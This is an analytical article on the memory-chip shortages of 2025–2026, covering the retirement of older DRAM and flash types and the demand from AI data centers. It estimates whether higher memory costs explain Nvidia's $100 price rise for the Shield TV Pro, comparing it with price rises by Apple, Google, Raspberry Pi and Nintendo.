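When a memory maker retires a product, it usually announces the end of life, sets a deadline for last orders and ships the final chips some months later. Customers who cannot switch in time buy extra stock, which drives up the price as supply shrinks.

LPDDR4X followed this pattern in 2025. That July, TrendForce's *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices* predicted that the major Korean and American makers would sharply reduce or end production in 2025 and 2026. LPDDR4X still made up about 42% of 2025 mobile DRAM output, measured in bits, and TrendForce expected its production to fall by a double-digit percentage by 2026. Many cheap phone processors did not support newer memory. Phone makers whose processors did support it had often chosen LPDDR4X anyway, because it was cheap and Chinese suppliers produced plenty of it.

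Phone makers rushed to stock up, which TrendForce named as the main reason contract prices were rising. In August, TrendForce's *DDR4, LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025) raised its forecast of the third-quarter price increase for LPDDR4X to between 38% and 43%, the largest quarterly increase in almost ten years. It forecast an increase of only 10% to 15% for LPDDR5X, whose supply was growing.

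The price of DDR4, the older memory in PCs and servers, rose even faster. TrendForce forecast an 85% to 90% increase in the same quarter for the DDR4 in televisions, network equipment and other consumer electronics. Memory makers served server customers first and PC makers second, so consumer electronics makers had to compete for what was left. TrendForce later reported that Samsung had kept to its plan to retire DDR4, despite rumours that high prices would change its mind.

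Because the Shield has 3 GB of memory, Nvidia may need to buy a size that few other customers still order. The 2017 model had two DRAM chips, according to TechInfoDepot. If the Pro also has two equal chips, each holds 12 Gb, but TrendForce's list of LPDDR4 prices covers chips of 8, 16 and 32 Gb. Phone makers are also dropping models with 2 GB or 3 GB, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), and most entry-level phones now have about 4 GB.

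### Why small flash became scarce

Older small eMMCs often contain MLC flash, which stores two bits per memory cell. Newer flash usually stores three bits per cell (TLC) and stacks its cells in many layers, instead of the single layer in older "2D" flash. Nobody outside Nvidia and its suppliers knows which kind current Shields use.

Samsung, once the largest supplier of MLC flash, announced in March 2025 that it would discontinue it, with final shipments in June 2026. Its main competitors were mostly making just enough for existing customers. TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026) predicted that world production capacity for MLC would therefore fall by 41.7% in 2026.

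Manufacturers had reasons unrelated to AI to stop making low-capacity flash chips. A modern flash chip commonly holds 512 Gb or more, while the Shield's entire storage is 128 Gb (16 GB). A factory that upgrades its process gets many more bits from each wafer but no longer produces chips with a low enough capacity for a cheap 16 GB drive. TrendForce's *Tight Supply of Low-Capacity NAND Flash and AI Upgrades* (2026) gives these process upgrades as one reason phones' average storage was set to grow in 2026 even though flash prices were rising.

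Prices rose steeply as the final shipments approached. Han's *eMMC shortage sends NAND prices soaring, with further gains ahead* reports that contract prices for MLC flash doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and could double again. In May, TrendForce's *MLC NAND Spot Prices Reportedly Triple Since Late 2025* (2026) relayed a Korean newspaper's report that the spot price of a 64 Gb MLC chip had risen by more than 300% since the end of 2025. The "triple" in the headline understates that figure, since a 300% rise is a quadrupling. Spot prices exaggerate what a regular customer pays, but even the contract price had at least doubled.

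Other old kinds of flash had the same problem by September, including NOR, which typically holds the start-up software in small devices, and SLC NAND, which stores one bit per cell. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* that manufacturers were moving capacity to more profitable chips.

### Did the old memory become more expensive than the new?

TrendForce predicted in July 2025 that LPDDR4X would soon cost more than LPDDR5X, its faster successor. It expected LPDDR5X to become plentiful in 2026, which would give phone makers another reason to switch.

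There is no public confirmation that this happened. At first, LPDDR4X prices rose faster than LPDDR5X prices. LPDDR4X became about 25% more expensive relative to LPDDR5X in the third quarter of 2025 alone, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts. In the second quarter of 2026, LPDDR5X rose by 78% to 83% and LPDDR4X by at least 70% to 75%. This made LPDDR4X about 4% cheaper relative to LPDDR5X. LPDDR5X became neither plentiful nor cheap, so the forecast was clearly wrong on that point.

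The reversal did happen with PC memory. In July 2025 an 8 GB DDR4 module became more expensive than a DDR5 module of the same size. It was also more expensive on 30 October 2026, when TrendForce (2026) listed average prices, apparently for contracts, of $170 for DDR4 and $165 for DDR5. The percentage changes in the same list imply that this 3% gap had narrowed from about 11% at the previous update.

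DDR3, which is older still, also became more expensive per gigabit than DDR5. Gizchina's *DDR4 Prices Are Jumping 50% This Quarter* (2026) gives early July spot prices of $3.19 per gigabit for a DDR3 chip and $2.94 for a DDR5 chip. TrendForce's price list from the end of January (2026) put a 4 Gb DDR3 chip at $4.00, and nine months later it cost $15.50.

### The jump in DDR4 prices in 2026

*Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026) reported in July that older chips were becoming more expensive as buyers and suppliers negotiated third-quarter contracts. Gizchina, citing the same outlet, reported that 8 Gb DDR4 prices were expected to rise by more than 50% in one quarter, whereas analysts had predicted 10% to 20%. The price was not final because negotiations were still under way.

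DDR4 became expensive partly because the big makers had mostly left the market, and the Taiwanese companies Nanya and Winbond could not meet demand. According to Gizchina, Nanya and Winbond charged considerably more than Samsung, which reserved its remaining DDR4 for long-term customers. Data centers also needed DDR4 for older servers and for the small DRAM caches in many enterprise SSDs. AI companies were therefore helping to use up DDR4 itself, as well as the factory space that could have made more of it.

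The DDR4 figure is a poor estimate of how much the price of the Shield's memory changed that quarter. DDR4 and LPDDR4X are different products with different customers, and the shortage of LPDDR4X was less severe by then. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) projected an average rise of 8% to 13% for mobile DRAM. It added that prices for mobile DRAM used in PCs and consumer devices were rising roughly in line with those of other DRAM, which were rising 13% to 18% at the time. The Shield is a consumer device, so the higher range probably fits it better.

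LPDDR4X had already become much more expensive. The increases TrendForce forecast for the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 would together have multiplied its price by 2.4, not counting the two quarters in between, when DRAM prices also rose steeply.

### Was AI really the cause?

Manufacturers would have retired these products even without an AI boom. They have replaced one generation of DRAM with another for decades, and the last customers for an old type often pay more. Samsung announced the end of MLC flash in March 2025, and makers had begun to announce the end of DDR4 and LPDDR4X by July. These announcements came before ordinary DRAM became severely scarce in the last quarter of that year. TrendForce's July 2025 report explained the LPDDR4X shortage without mentioning AI.

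AI still affected the timing. By the summer of 2025, TrendForce found that server orders were crowding out other DDR4 buyers, and higher profits on server memory and HBM gave manufacturers a reason to close old production lines sooner.

TrendForce's 2025 forecasts help to separate the two causes because they show what it expected from the retirement. It expected LPDDR4X prices to keep rising into at least early 2026, then ease as phone makers moved to LPDDR5X. A related TrendForce report, *LPDDR4X Supply Shrinks, Prices Surge*, predicted that the market would stabilise gradually by the end of 2026. Nvidia could not have switched the Shield to LPDDR5X, but it would have benefited from phone makers switching because that would have left more LPDDR4X for other buyers.

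LPDDR5X is a useful comparison because nobody was retiring it, yet its price still rose by about 80% in a single quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, LPDDR4X prices rose far more than LPDDR5X prices, which suggests that the retirement of LPDDR4X and the panic buying were mainly responsible. In the second quarter of 2026, the two rose by similar amounts, so most of that increase must have had a shared cause, and AI demand is the obvious candidate.

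This comparison is imperfect because some buyers can use either type. As LPDDR4X was retired, phone makers who switched to LPDDR5X added to demand for it, which probably raised its price a little. That extra demand could hardly have caused an 80% rise in three months, especially when phone makers were cutting their production plans.

AI demand also removed the usual remedies for a shortage of old memory. Normally, smaller manufacturers take over products that the leaders drop, and customers who can change their designs move to the next generation. In 2026 the smaller manufacturers had too little capacity, and the next generation was just as scarce. Micron did restart mass production of DDR4 and LPDDR4 at a factory in Virginia, according to Gizchina, so high prices can bring some supply back. But in September, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) found that the original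 manufacturers were leaving older products faster to make more server DRAM and HBM, while other suppliers filled part of the gap.

Retirement explains more of the rise in flash prices. A planned cut of over 40% in capacity would make any product expensive if its customers could not easily switch. AI also had some effect, since TrendForce relayed Korean reports that Samsung would convert its last 2D flash line into a facility for its newest DRAM. For the quarter when MLC contract prices doubled, TrendForce had forecast a rise of 55% to 60% in flash prices overall. That forecast rise was more than half as large as the rise in MLC, and AI data centers were the main reason for it.

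The planned retirement of the Shield's type of DRAM probably caused most of its price increase in 2025, and AI probably caused most of the much larger increase in 2026. The split is harder to estimate for flash without knowing whether the box contains MLC or TLC.

### Signs of easing, and the outlook for 2027

The market for older memory had begun to calm by the time Nvidia raised the Shield's price. In the first half of 2026, phone makers accepted almost any price suppliers quoted. By August they had 12 to 14 weeks of mobile DRAM in stock and were in less of a hurry to buy. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *Samsung Is Increasing LPDDR And Commodity DRAM Prices By Over 20%* that Samsung wanted to raise LPDDR prices by more than 20%. A month later, TrendForce put Samsung's actual increases for smartphone memory in the mid single digits.

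TrendForce expected contract prices for smartphone DRAM to stay flat or rise slightly in the fourth quarter. Spot prices had eased as consumer demand weakened. SK hynix and CXMT could still raise their prices, because both had been charging less than Samsung and were trying to catch up.

Flash prices showed clearer signs of falling. Phone makers were mostly using up their stocks of eMMC and its faster successor, UFS, and Evertiq reported that they were buying only enough to stay on good terms with suppliers. TrendForce found that eMMCs with MLC flash were getting slightly cheaper in the fourth quarter as customers switched to other products, presumably eMMCs with TLC. It expected larger price cuts in the first quarter of 2027. Chinese suppliers were also gaining market share, which limited price increases for TLC eMMC and UFS.

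If MLC contract prices doubled twice in the first half of 2026, as Han thought possible, they would have to fall by 75% to return to their level at the end of 2025. A 30% fall would still leave them at 2.8 times that level.

Flash could become noticeably cheaper later in 2027. Khan (2026), in *Korean, US And Japanese Suppliers Race To Upgrade Fabs*, reported that the shortage should ease by late in the year as manufacturers increase production. A July TrendForce report on 2027 went further, with "NAND Flash Oversupply" in its title alongside "DRAM Structural Tightness". New factories may not produce small, older types of chip, but plentiful TLC flash would help anyone who can use it inside an eMMC. However, AppleInsider's *Micron confirms it's not making mobile NAND storage anymore* (2026) reported in December that Micron had stopped making phone storage to concentrate on data centers.

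LPDDR4X is less likely to become cheap. Demand could weaken, because people who bought phones early in 2026 to avoid higher prices will not need new ones in 2027. But cheaper phones still depend on LPDDR4X, as TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* (2026) noted, and the leading makers are still moving capacity to servers. TrendForce expects this to keep contract prices high even while buyers resist further increases. In 2027, LPDDR4X will most likely stay near its late-2026 price, with small falls possible if Chinese production grows quickly. For Nvidia, finding a supplier for the Shield's unusual amount of memory may be a bigger problem than another large price increase.

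## What the memory in a Shield TV Pro costs

The Shield TV Pro may contain too little memory for the shortage to explain its price rise. Olšan calls its 3 GB of DRAM and 16 GB of flash minimal by today's standards and doubts that production costs could have risen by close to $100, especially with a processor made on an old manufacturing process.

By October 2026, the contract price of one common kind of DRAM was almost 17 times as high as in early 2025, and at that rate even 3 GB is expensive. Olšan would be right at early 2025 prices, when 3 GB cost about $5 and even a tripling would have added only $10.

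### The calculation with DDR4

The easiest price to use is TrendForce's for an 8 Gb DDR4 chip. The chip holds 1 GB, so its price is the price per gigabyte. TrendForce's average rose from $1.65 on 30 April 2025 (TrendForce, 2025) to $27.50 on 30 October 2026.

The average DRAM contract price rose from $26 in September to $27.50 in October, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. 전 (2026), in *10월 D램 가격 5.7% 상승…낸드는 보합 전환*, reported the same monthly rise on the day TrendForce updated its table.

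For the Shield's 3 GB, the calculation is:

- Spring 2025: 3 × $1.65 = $4.95
- October 2026: 3 × $27.50 = $82.50
- Increase: $77.55

The October average came out four weeks after the press noticed Nvidia's new price, so the September figure better reflects what Nvidia knew when it decided. At September's $26 per gigabyte, the increase is $73. 이데일리's *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (2026) reported that the price was already $25 in August, 4.4 times the price a year earlier.

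The starting date makes little difference to the increase. The April 2025 price of $1.65 was low, but this chip cost $2.90 when TrendForce began tracking it in June 2016, and the increase from then to October 2026 is still $74.

A bigger problem is that the Shield's processor needs LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X, and DDR4 is only a stand-in. Even within DDR4, the price per gigabyte differs between single chips and finished modules. In TrendForce's October table, a 4 Gb chip cost $16, or $32 per gigabyte, while an 8 GB module cost $170, or about $21 per gigabyte.

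That module price is oddly low, since eight separate 1 GB chips would have cost $220. One would expect a module to cost more than its chips, as it did in April 2025 ($17.25 against $13.20). PC makers buying modules in late 2026 were evidently paying much less for DDR4 than companies buying loose chips. At the module rate, the cost of 3 GB would have risen by about $57 rather than $78.

### A price for the Shield's own type of memory

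TrendForce also tracks contract prices for LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X but shows them only to subscribers. The nearest public figure in dollars is for LPDDR5. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts its early 2026 price at about $10 per gigabyte, three times the price in the first quarter of 2025, according to Saleem's *Mobile DRAM Prices Expected To Increase By ~100% Quarter-Over-Quarter*.

LPDDR4X probably also cost about $10 per gigabyte in the first quarter of 2026, since TrendForce (2025) had already found it catching up with LPDDR5X in price.

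TrendForce's later estimates can bring that figure up to date. TrendForce expected LPDDR4X to rise by at least 70% to 75% in the second quarter. In the third, according to TrendForce, low-power DRAM for consumer devices was rising about as fast as other DRAM. In the autumn, TrendForce separately estimated that quarter's rise in ordinary DRAM at 13% to 18%. Using the midpoints:

$10 × 1.725 × 1.155 ≈ $19.90 per gigabyte

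Using the 8% to 13% that TrendForce projected for mobile DRAM as a whole, the result would be about $19. At $19.90 per gigabyte, three gigabytes would cost about $60. In early 2025 they would have cost $10 at the LPDDR5 price, and probably less, so the increase is at least $50. Saleem expected LPDDR5 to reach $19.30 to $19.80 as early as the second quarter, but that relied on a forecast that prices would almost double, and TrendForce's estimate in May was lower.

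#### Evidence from Raspberry Pi

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, buys LPDDR4 memory for its two newest main models. In April 2026, it wrote that the price of this memory had risen sevenfold in a year. It did not give the price in dollars, but the increases in its computers' prices help in estimating it.

According to BGR's *Not Even The Raspberry Pi Is Safe From The RAM Crisis* (2026), the price of the 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5 had risen from $80 to $175 by April, and that of the 16 GB version from $120 to $305. Both increases come to about $12 per gigabyte. Raspberry Pi says it passes on only part of its higher costs. If so, by April, before the summer's increases, LPDDR4 had become at least $12 per gigabyte more expensive, or about $35 for the amount in a Shield.

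In April, Raspberry Pi also launched a computer with 3 GB of DRAM, the same amount as the Shield TV Pro. The whole computer cost $83.75, only slightly more than the DDR4 calculation gives for 3 GB of memory alone in October. The two figures do not contradict each other, because DDR4 was much cheaper in April, at $16 per gigabyte according to TrendForce (2026).

Other makers of such computers were in the same position. In *DRAM pricing is killing the hobbyist SBC market*, Geerling (2026) asked several of them and found that low-power DRAM had become more than half the cost of a board. This finding was for models with 4 GB or more, but it shows how a few chips can make up most of the cost of a cheap device.

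#### Evidence from cheap phones

Phone parts costs suggest a lower price for LPDDR4X. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, memory would account for 43% of the parts cost of phones with a wholesale price under $200, 6 GB of LPDDR4X and 128 GB of eMMC storage.

If the parts of such a phone cost $150, the memory would cost $64.50. At $10 per gigabyte, the DRAM would cost $60, leaving $4.50 for 128 GB of flash, which is far too little. Unless the parts cost nearly as much as the phone, its maker must have paid less than $10 per gigabyte for the DRAM.

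With the same percentage increases, a first-quarter price of $7 per gigabyte would reach about $14 in the third quarter, roughly half the October price of DDR4. Large phone makers buy millions of chips and probably get better prices than Nvidia can for a niche television box, but they are the main customers for LPDDR4X, so their prices are a good reason to include a case at half the DDR4 price.

Memory costs kept rising after that estimate. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) found that the components of cheap phones cost 70% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, and that memory accounted for almost all of the increase.

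### Adding the flash

The cost of the Shield's storage depends mainly on whether it uses scarce MLC flash or the more common TLC. TrendForce tracks the contract price of a 16 GB eMMC but does not publish it.

Cailian Press (财联社) reports that the contract price of a 128 Gb (16 GB) MLC chip was $30.61 in both September and October 2026. An eMMC also needs a controller and a package, but their cost has presumably changed much less, so the increase can be calculated without them.

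Han reported that MLC contract prices doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's *eMMC/UFS Contract Price 2Q26* (2026) found that the price of eMMCs with MLC or older TLC flash doubled in the second. Halving $30.61 twice gives a price of about $7.65 at the end of 2025, or less if the price also rose in the third quarter of 2026. MLC flash for a Shield therefore became at least $23 more expensive in 2026. Flash prices had also risen throughout 2025, so the increase since that spring is larger, between $23 and $30.61.

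TLC would be much cheaper. In March 2026, DRAMeXchange (2026), TrendForce's price-tracking service, listed a spot price of $6.45 for a 128 Gb TLC chip sold on an uncut wafer. Two 64 Gb MLC chips, which hold the same amount, cost $18.70. If the TLC price doubled in the second quarter, it reached about $13, an increase of perhaps $10 since early 2025. This estimate is crude because it applies a contract-price increase to a spot price.

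It could also be too high. DRAMeXchange listed a complete 16 GB microSD card at $2.47 on the same day, although card makers can use lower grades of flash than Nvidia would want for an operating system. According to TrendForce's *eMMC/UFS Contract Price 3Q26* (2026), Chinese suppliers won most orders that summer by raising their prices less than their rivals. Nvidia could have saved money by buying from them.

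The flash adds about $10 if it is TLC and between $23 and $31 if it is MLC. By late November, TrendForce (2026) reported that all MLC contract prices were falling, so Nvidia announced the price rise when MLC flash was near its peak price.

### How much the result varies

The table shows how the cost of the DRAM changes under different assumptions. The DDR4 rows start from the April 2025 DDR4 price, or half of it in the half-price case. The other rows start from $3.33 per gigabyte, the LPDDR5 price in early 2025. No row includes the cost of flash.

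| Assumption | Price per GB | Cost of 3 GB | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 price, October 2026 | $27.50 | $82.50 | $78 |
| LPDDR4X estimate, third quarter of 2026 | $19.90 | $60 | $50 |
| Half the DDR4 price, October 2026 | $13.75 | $41 | $39 |
| Bought in April 2026 at the DDR4 price | $16.00 | $48 | $43 |
| Bought in August 2025 at the DDR4 price | $5.70 | $17 | $12 |
| Long-term contract at its maximum price | $21.10 | $63 | $53 |
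| Long-term contract at its minimum price | $7.80 | $23 | $13 |

At recent prices, the memory costs about $49 more in the half-price case with TLC flash, and $73 to $81 more using the LPDDR4X estimate with MLC flash. The most likely increase is therefore about $50 to $80. The increase reaches $100 only with the full DDR4 price and MLC flash, and DDR4 is the least suitable DRAM price because the Shield cannot use that type of memory.

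The cost of the memory depends more on when Nvidia bought it than on its type. Nvidia could have stocked up on LPDDR4X in the summer of 2025, as phone makers did. DRAM bought then would have added only about $12 to the cost of each Shield.

Raspberry Pi's *Final results 2025* (2026) credited a stock of memory bought at lower prices with helping the company's profits. Later in 2026, BusinessCloud quoted the company as expecting to earn less per unit in the second half of the year as that stock ran out. If Nvidia also had cheaper memory and it ran out at about the same time, the cost of each Shield could have jumped even though market prices had risen over a year. That would fit the timing of a single $100 increase, but Nvidia has not mentioned any such stock.

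Even if Nvidia is using memory it bought earlier, it will have to replace each chip at the current price if it intends to keep making the Shield. A company planning ahead might therefore raise its price before the cheaper chips run out.

A long-term contract would probably have saved Nvidia less. Saleem describes contracts in which the price of 64 GB of DRAM can move with the market between about $500 and about $1,350. The maximum works out to about $21 per gigabyte, and LPDDR4X cost about $20 per gigabyte in the third quarter, so the limit would not yet have protected Nvidia. The minimum would matter only if prices collapsed. These terms may not apply to LPDDR4X, since 64 GB is a typical size for a server module. An older fixed-price contract would have saved far more, if a supplier retiring the product had agreed to one.

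### The break-even price

If only the price of DRAM had changed, it would have to rise by $33.33 per gigabyte, from $1.65 to about $35, to add $100 to the cost of a Shield. This compares Nvidia's cost with the shop price and ignores the margins that Nvidia and the shops add.

The average DDR4 contract price of $27.50 is below the break-even point, and the LPDDR4X estimate of about $20 is well below it. But TrendForce's October DDR4 prices ranged from $25 to $36, and a customer paying $36 would have passed the break-even point with DRAM alone.

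Higher flash costs lower the break-even point for DRAM. If flash added $10, DRAM would need to rise by $30 per gigabyte. If MLC flash added the full $31, DRAM would need to rise by only $23 per gigabyte. DDR4 did rise that much, but LPDDR4X would have to cost about $26 per gigabyte, roughly a third more than the estimate here.

Nvidia might have paid that much if it had to buy on the spot market. In March 2026, DRAMeXchange put the average spot price of an 8 Gb DDR4 chip at $33.40, when the contract price was about $13. At that spot price, the three chips needed for 3 GB cost about $100. On the same list, 8 Gb DDR4 chips sold with only basic testing were $6.91. Depending on the grade, one company could therefore pay almost five times as much as another for the same amount of DDR4 on the same day.

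### What Nvidia's purchase prices would settle

Market data cannot show where Nvidia falls in these ranges. That would require knowing what Nvidia paid for the DRAM and eMMC in current Shields, when it bought them, and what it paid for the previous batch. The previous batch matters because prices could have risen much less between the two purchases than they have since spring 2025.

The price Nvidia pays for the Shield's memory is especially hard to estimate because Nvidia also buys huge amounts of low-power DRAM for its AI servers. A supplier might offer it a good price on a small order of LPDDR4X to keep that business. But TrendForce reported in mid-2026 that low-power DRAM was so scarce that Nvidia had decided to put less of it in the memory modules of its next server platforms. If Nvidia could not get enough for its most profitable products, it probably had little power to demand cheap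 memory for the Shield.

If Nvidia is paying about $14 per gigabyte for DRAM and using TLC flash, memory accounts for about half of the $100. If it is paying $27 per gigabyte and using MLC flash, memory accounts for essentially all of it.

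## Whether Nvidia passed on a cost or had other reasons

Nvidia probably pays $50 to $80 more for the memory in a Shield TV Pro than it did in early 2025, but it raised the price by $100. Companies often raise prices by more than their costs have risen, because they and the shops that sell their products tend to think of profit as a percentage. The extra $20 to $50 therefore does not show that Nvidia used the shortage as an excuse.

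### How a $60 cost can add $90 to a price

Pass-through is 100% when a seller raises its price by the same number of dollars as its cost rose. It is above 100% when the seller keeps its profit at the same percentage of the price, because its profit in dollars then rises along with its cost.

Nvidia does not publish its costs for the Shield, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a box sells for $200, the shop keeps 10% of that, and Nvidia spends $133 to make and deliver it. Higher memory prices then add $60 to the cost of each box.

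| | Before | Same profit in dollars | Same profit in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's cost | $133 | $193 | $193 |
| Nvidia's profit | $47 | $47 | $68 |
| Shop's share | $20 | $20 | $29 |
| Retail price | $200 | $260 | $290 |

In the last column, the pass-through is 150%. Nvidia still keeps 26% of what the shop pays for the box, but it earns $21 more on each one. In a mixed case, where Nvidia adds only its $60 and the shop still takes its 10%, the price would be about $267. When Nvidia sells through its own online store, it also keeps the shop's share.

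At these percentages, an extra memory cost of $50 to $80 would raise the price by $75 to $120, a range that includes the actual rise of $100. Simons guessed that Nvidia wanted to maintain its profit margin, which assumes something like the last column. If Nvidia and the shops had added only the dollar amount of the extra cost, memory alone would have raised the price to between $250 and $280.

Which method makes more money depends on how customers respond. Economists use two simple cases for a company without close competitors. In one, every extra dollar on the price drives away the same number of buyers. The company then earns the most by passing on half the cost increase, $30 out of $60, and accepting less profit per box to keep more customers. In the other, every 1% increase in price drives away the same percentage of buyers. If that percentage is 3%, the most profitable price is always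 3 ÷ (3 − 1) = 1.5 times the cost per box, so a $60 cost increase raises the price by $90. Shield buyers who want features that few other boxes have may be closer to the second case, but only sales figures could show this, and Nvidia does not release them.

Nvidia probably had to raise the price somewhat if it wanted to keep making the box. In this example, at the old price, Nvidia would receive $180 from the shop for a box that now cost it $193.

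### How other companies raised their prices

Price rises on other devices in 2026 offer a rough check on Nvidia's. Google raised its TV Streamer from $99.99 to $149.99 without changing the hardware. Finn wrote that Google, like its rivals, attributed the rise to component costs, but Droid Life reported that Google had changed the price in its store without giving details.

Apple raised the price of both versions of the Apple TV on 25 June, according to MacRumors' *Apple TV and HomePod Just Went Up in Price* (2026). Stuff lists their storage as 64 GB and 128 GB. Google's box has 4 GB of DRAM. The Apple TV has the same amount by most accounts, although Apple does not publish the figure.

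Raspberry Pi sells otherwise identical boards with different amounts of memory, so its prices are especially useful for isolating the effect of memory costs. It raised them in February, April, October and November. Raspberry Pi's *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) lists the February increases, OMG! Ubuntu (2026) lists the resulting prices, and TweakTown's *Raspberry Pi hikes prices by up to $150* lists the prices after the April rise. The table adds up all the 2026 increases for the Raspberry Pi 5.

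| Device | Old price | New price | Rise | Rise in percent | DRAM | Rise per GB of DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield TV Pro | $199.99 | $299.99 | $100 | 50% | 3 GB | $33.33 |
| Google TV Streamer | $99.99 | $149.99 | $50 | 50% | 4 GB | $12.50 |
| Apple TV, 64 GB storage | $129 | $199 | $70 | 54% | 4 GB | $17.50 |
| Apple TV, 128 GB storage | $149 | $249 | $100 | 67% | 4 GB | $25.00 |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | $50 | 11% | 12 GB | $4.17 |
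| Raspberry Pi 5, 1 GB | $45 | $45 | $0 | 0% | 1 GB | $0 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 2 GB | $55 | $77.50 | $22.50 | 41% | 2 GB | $11.25 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 4 GB | $70 | $110 | $40 | 57% | 4 GB | $10.00 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | $95 | $175 | $80 | 84% | 8 GB | $10.00 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 16 GB | $145 | $385 | $240 | 166% | 16 GB | $15.00 |

Nvidia's percentage increase is ordinary for a streaming box, but its increase per gigabyte of DRAM is by far the largest in the table. The Shield's price would have risen by $37.50 at Google's per-gigabyte rate, and by $30 to $45 at the rates for the Raspberry Pi boards with 2 GB or more.

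Dividing each price rise by DRAM alone exaggerates the difference between devices, because the rise also has to cover flash. Apple's prices make it possible to separate the two. The 128 GB Apple TV used to cost $20 more than the 64 GB one and now costs $50 more. The 128 GB model also has an Ethernet port, but the cost of a port has hardly changed, so Apple is presumably charging an extra $30 for 64 GB of flash, or about 47 cents per gigabyte. Flash would then account for $30 of the 64 GB model's $70 rise. That leaves $40 for its 4 GB of DRAM and everything else, or $10 per gigabyte of DRAM, the same as Raspberry Pi added for its 4 GB and 8 GB boards. At Apple's rates, the Shield's price would rise by about $38.

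Nvidia therefore either pays more for its memory than these companies or passes on more of the cost, and both are likely. Apple buys far more memory than Nvidia needs for the Shield. Raspberry Pi says it passes on only a portion of its extra costs, and it has not raised the price of its 1 GB board even though the memory on it costs several times what it used to. Google can also earn money from a streaming box after selling it, through advertising and subscriptions. The price increases at these companies are better treated as a minimum estimate of how much memory has added to costs.

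Prices can diverge quickly when one size of memory chip is hard to find. In November, Raspberry Pi raised the price of its 16 GB model by $80 in a single step but left the 8 GB model's price unchanged. Upton (2026), in *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*, attributed the increase to a lack of alternative suppliers for 16 GB DRAM and shortages of other components. The Shield's 3 GB is much smaller, but it is also an amount few other customers want.

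### Why the Switch 2 rose by only $50

Olšan's comparison with the Switch 2 remains the best argument against the cost explanation. Estimates put the price increase for the Shield's DRAM at roughly $13 to $17 per gigabyte. If the Switch 2's DRAM had risen by as much, its 12 GB alone would cost Nintendo $155 to $200 more, but Nintendo raised the console's price by only $50.

Nintendo's forecast shows that it expected to pay far less than that. In May 2026, Nintendo (2026) built about 100 billion yen of extra costs into its forecast for the year to March 2027, to cover tariffs and more expensive components, chiefly memory. It expected to ship 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles in that year, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M*. The extra costs come to about 6,060 yen per console, or $40 at the exchange rate Nintendo assumed. Memory's share must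 be smaller, because the total includes tariffs and Nintendo's other hardware.

The Switch 2 comparison is therefore weak evidence of the market price of memory. Nintendo was paying far less for memory than a small buyer would have in mid-2026, for reasons its executives have partly explained. In Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026* (2026), its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, told investors that the company was securing memory through long-term discussions with its suppliers. Nintendo also had a stock of components and finished consoles. Furukawa did not expect the higher memory prices to have an immediate effect on profits, even in the following financial year.

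Nintendo's size partly explains this. It sold 19.86 million Switch 2 consoles in the first ten months, and a supplier has good reason to look after a customer that will order millions of identical chips for years. Mass production also lowers the cost of other parts, which can offset some of the increase in memory costs.

The type of memory probably matters less than the contracts. The Switch 2 uses LPDDR5X, which manufacturers were not retiring, so Nintendo could sign contracts for years ahead. A supplier about to shut down an LPDDR4X production line cannot offer such long contracts. But the market price of LPDDR5X also rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, so newer memory would not have protected Nintendo without the contracts.

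Games give Nintendo another reason to hold the price down. Furukawa described the second and third years of the Switch 2 as very important, since every console sold creates a customer for software. Nintendo tries not to sell consoles at a loss, but it can accept a small profit on them. Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) described the console's margins as "razor-thin". With margins that thin, a price rise that keeps the same percentage margin is barely larger than the increase in cost.

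Even so, memory was not the only factor in Nintendo's prices. Every Switch 2 contains the same amount of memory, but the increases announced in May ranged from about 6% in Europe to 20% in Japan, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 Price Hike Confirmed*. Furukawa also cited exchange rates and the price of oil, and said Nintendo was passing on only "a portion of our costs".

### Other reasons Nvidia may have had

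#### Too small a product to bother with

Olšan suggests that Nvidia may no longer care enough about the Shield to look for favourable memory contracts. This is easy to believe. If, for example, Nvidia made 100,000 Shields a year and could save $20 on each by finding a better supplier, it would save $2 million a year. But staff who could be working on AI servers would have to find the chips, test them with an old processor and negotiate a contract.

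Raspberry Pi does this work because its business is selling boards. Upton wrote that the company was approving alternative parts to be able to buy from more suppliers. In April it introduced a board with 3 GB of memory so that customers would not have to pay for capacity they did not need.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows how hard it has looked for cheaper memory. If Olšan is right, higher memory costs still explain the price rise, but Nvidia made little effort to reduce them. Its costs would then be near the top of the estimated range, and its customers would be paying more because of both the shortage and Nvidia's lack of effort.

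#### Earning more on the last boxes

Olšan also suggests that Nvidia may be planning to drop the Shield TV Pro soon and may want more money for the boxes that remain. In that case the current price of memory would be irrelevant, because Nvidia paid for the memory in those boxes when it built them. A company that won't make any more boxes should charge whatever price will sell the rest by the time it wants them gone. Nvidia has announced no successor, the Pro's processor is a version of one from 2015, and the company has just dropped the cheaper model.

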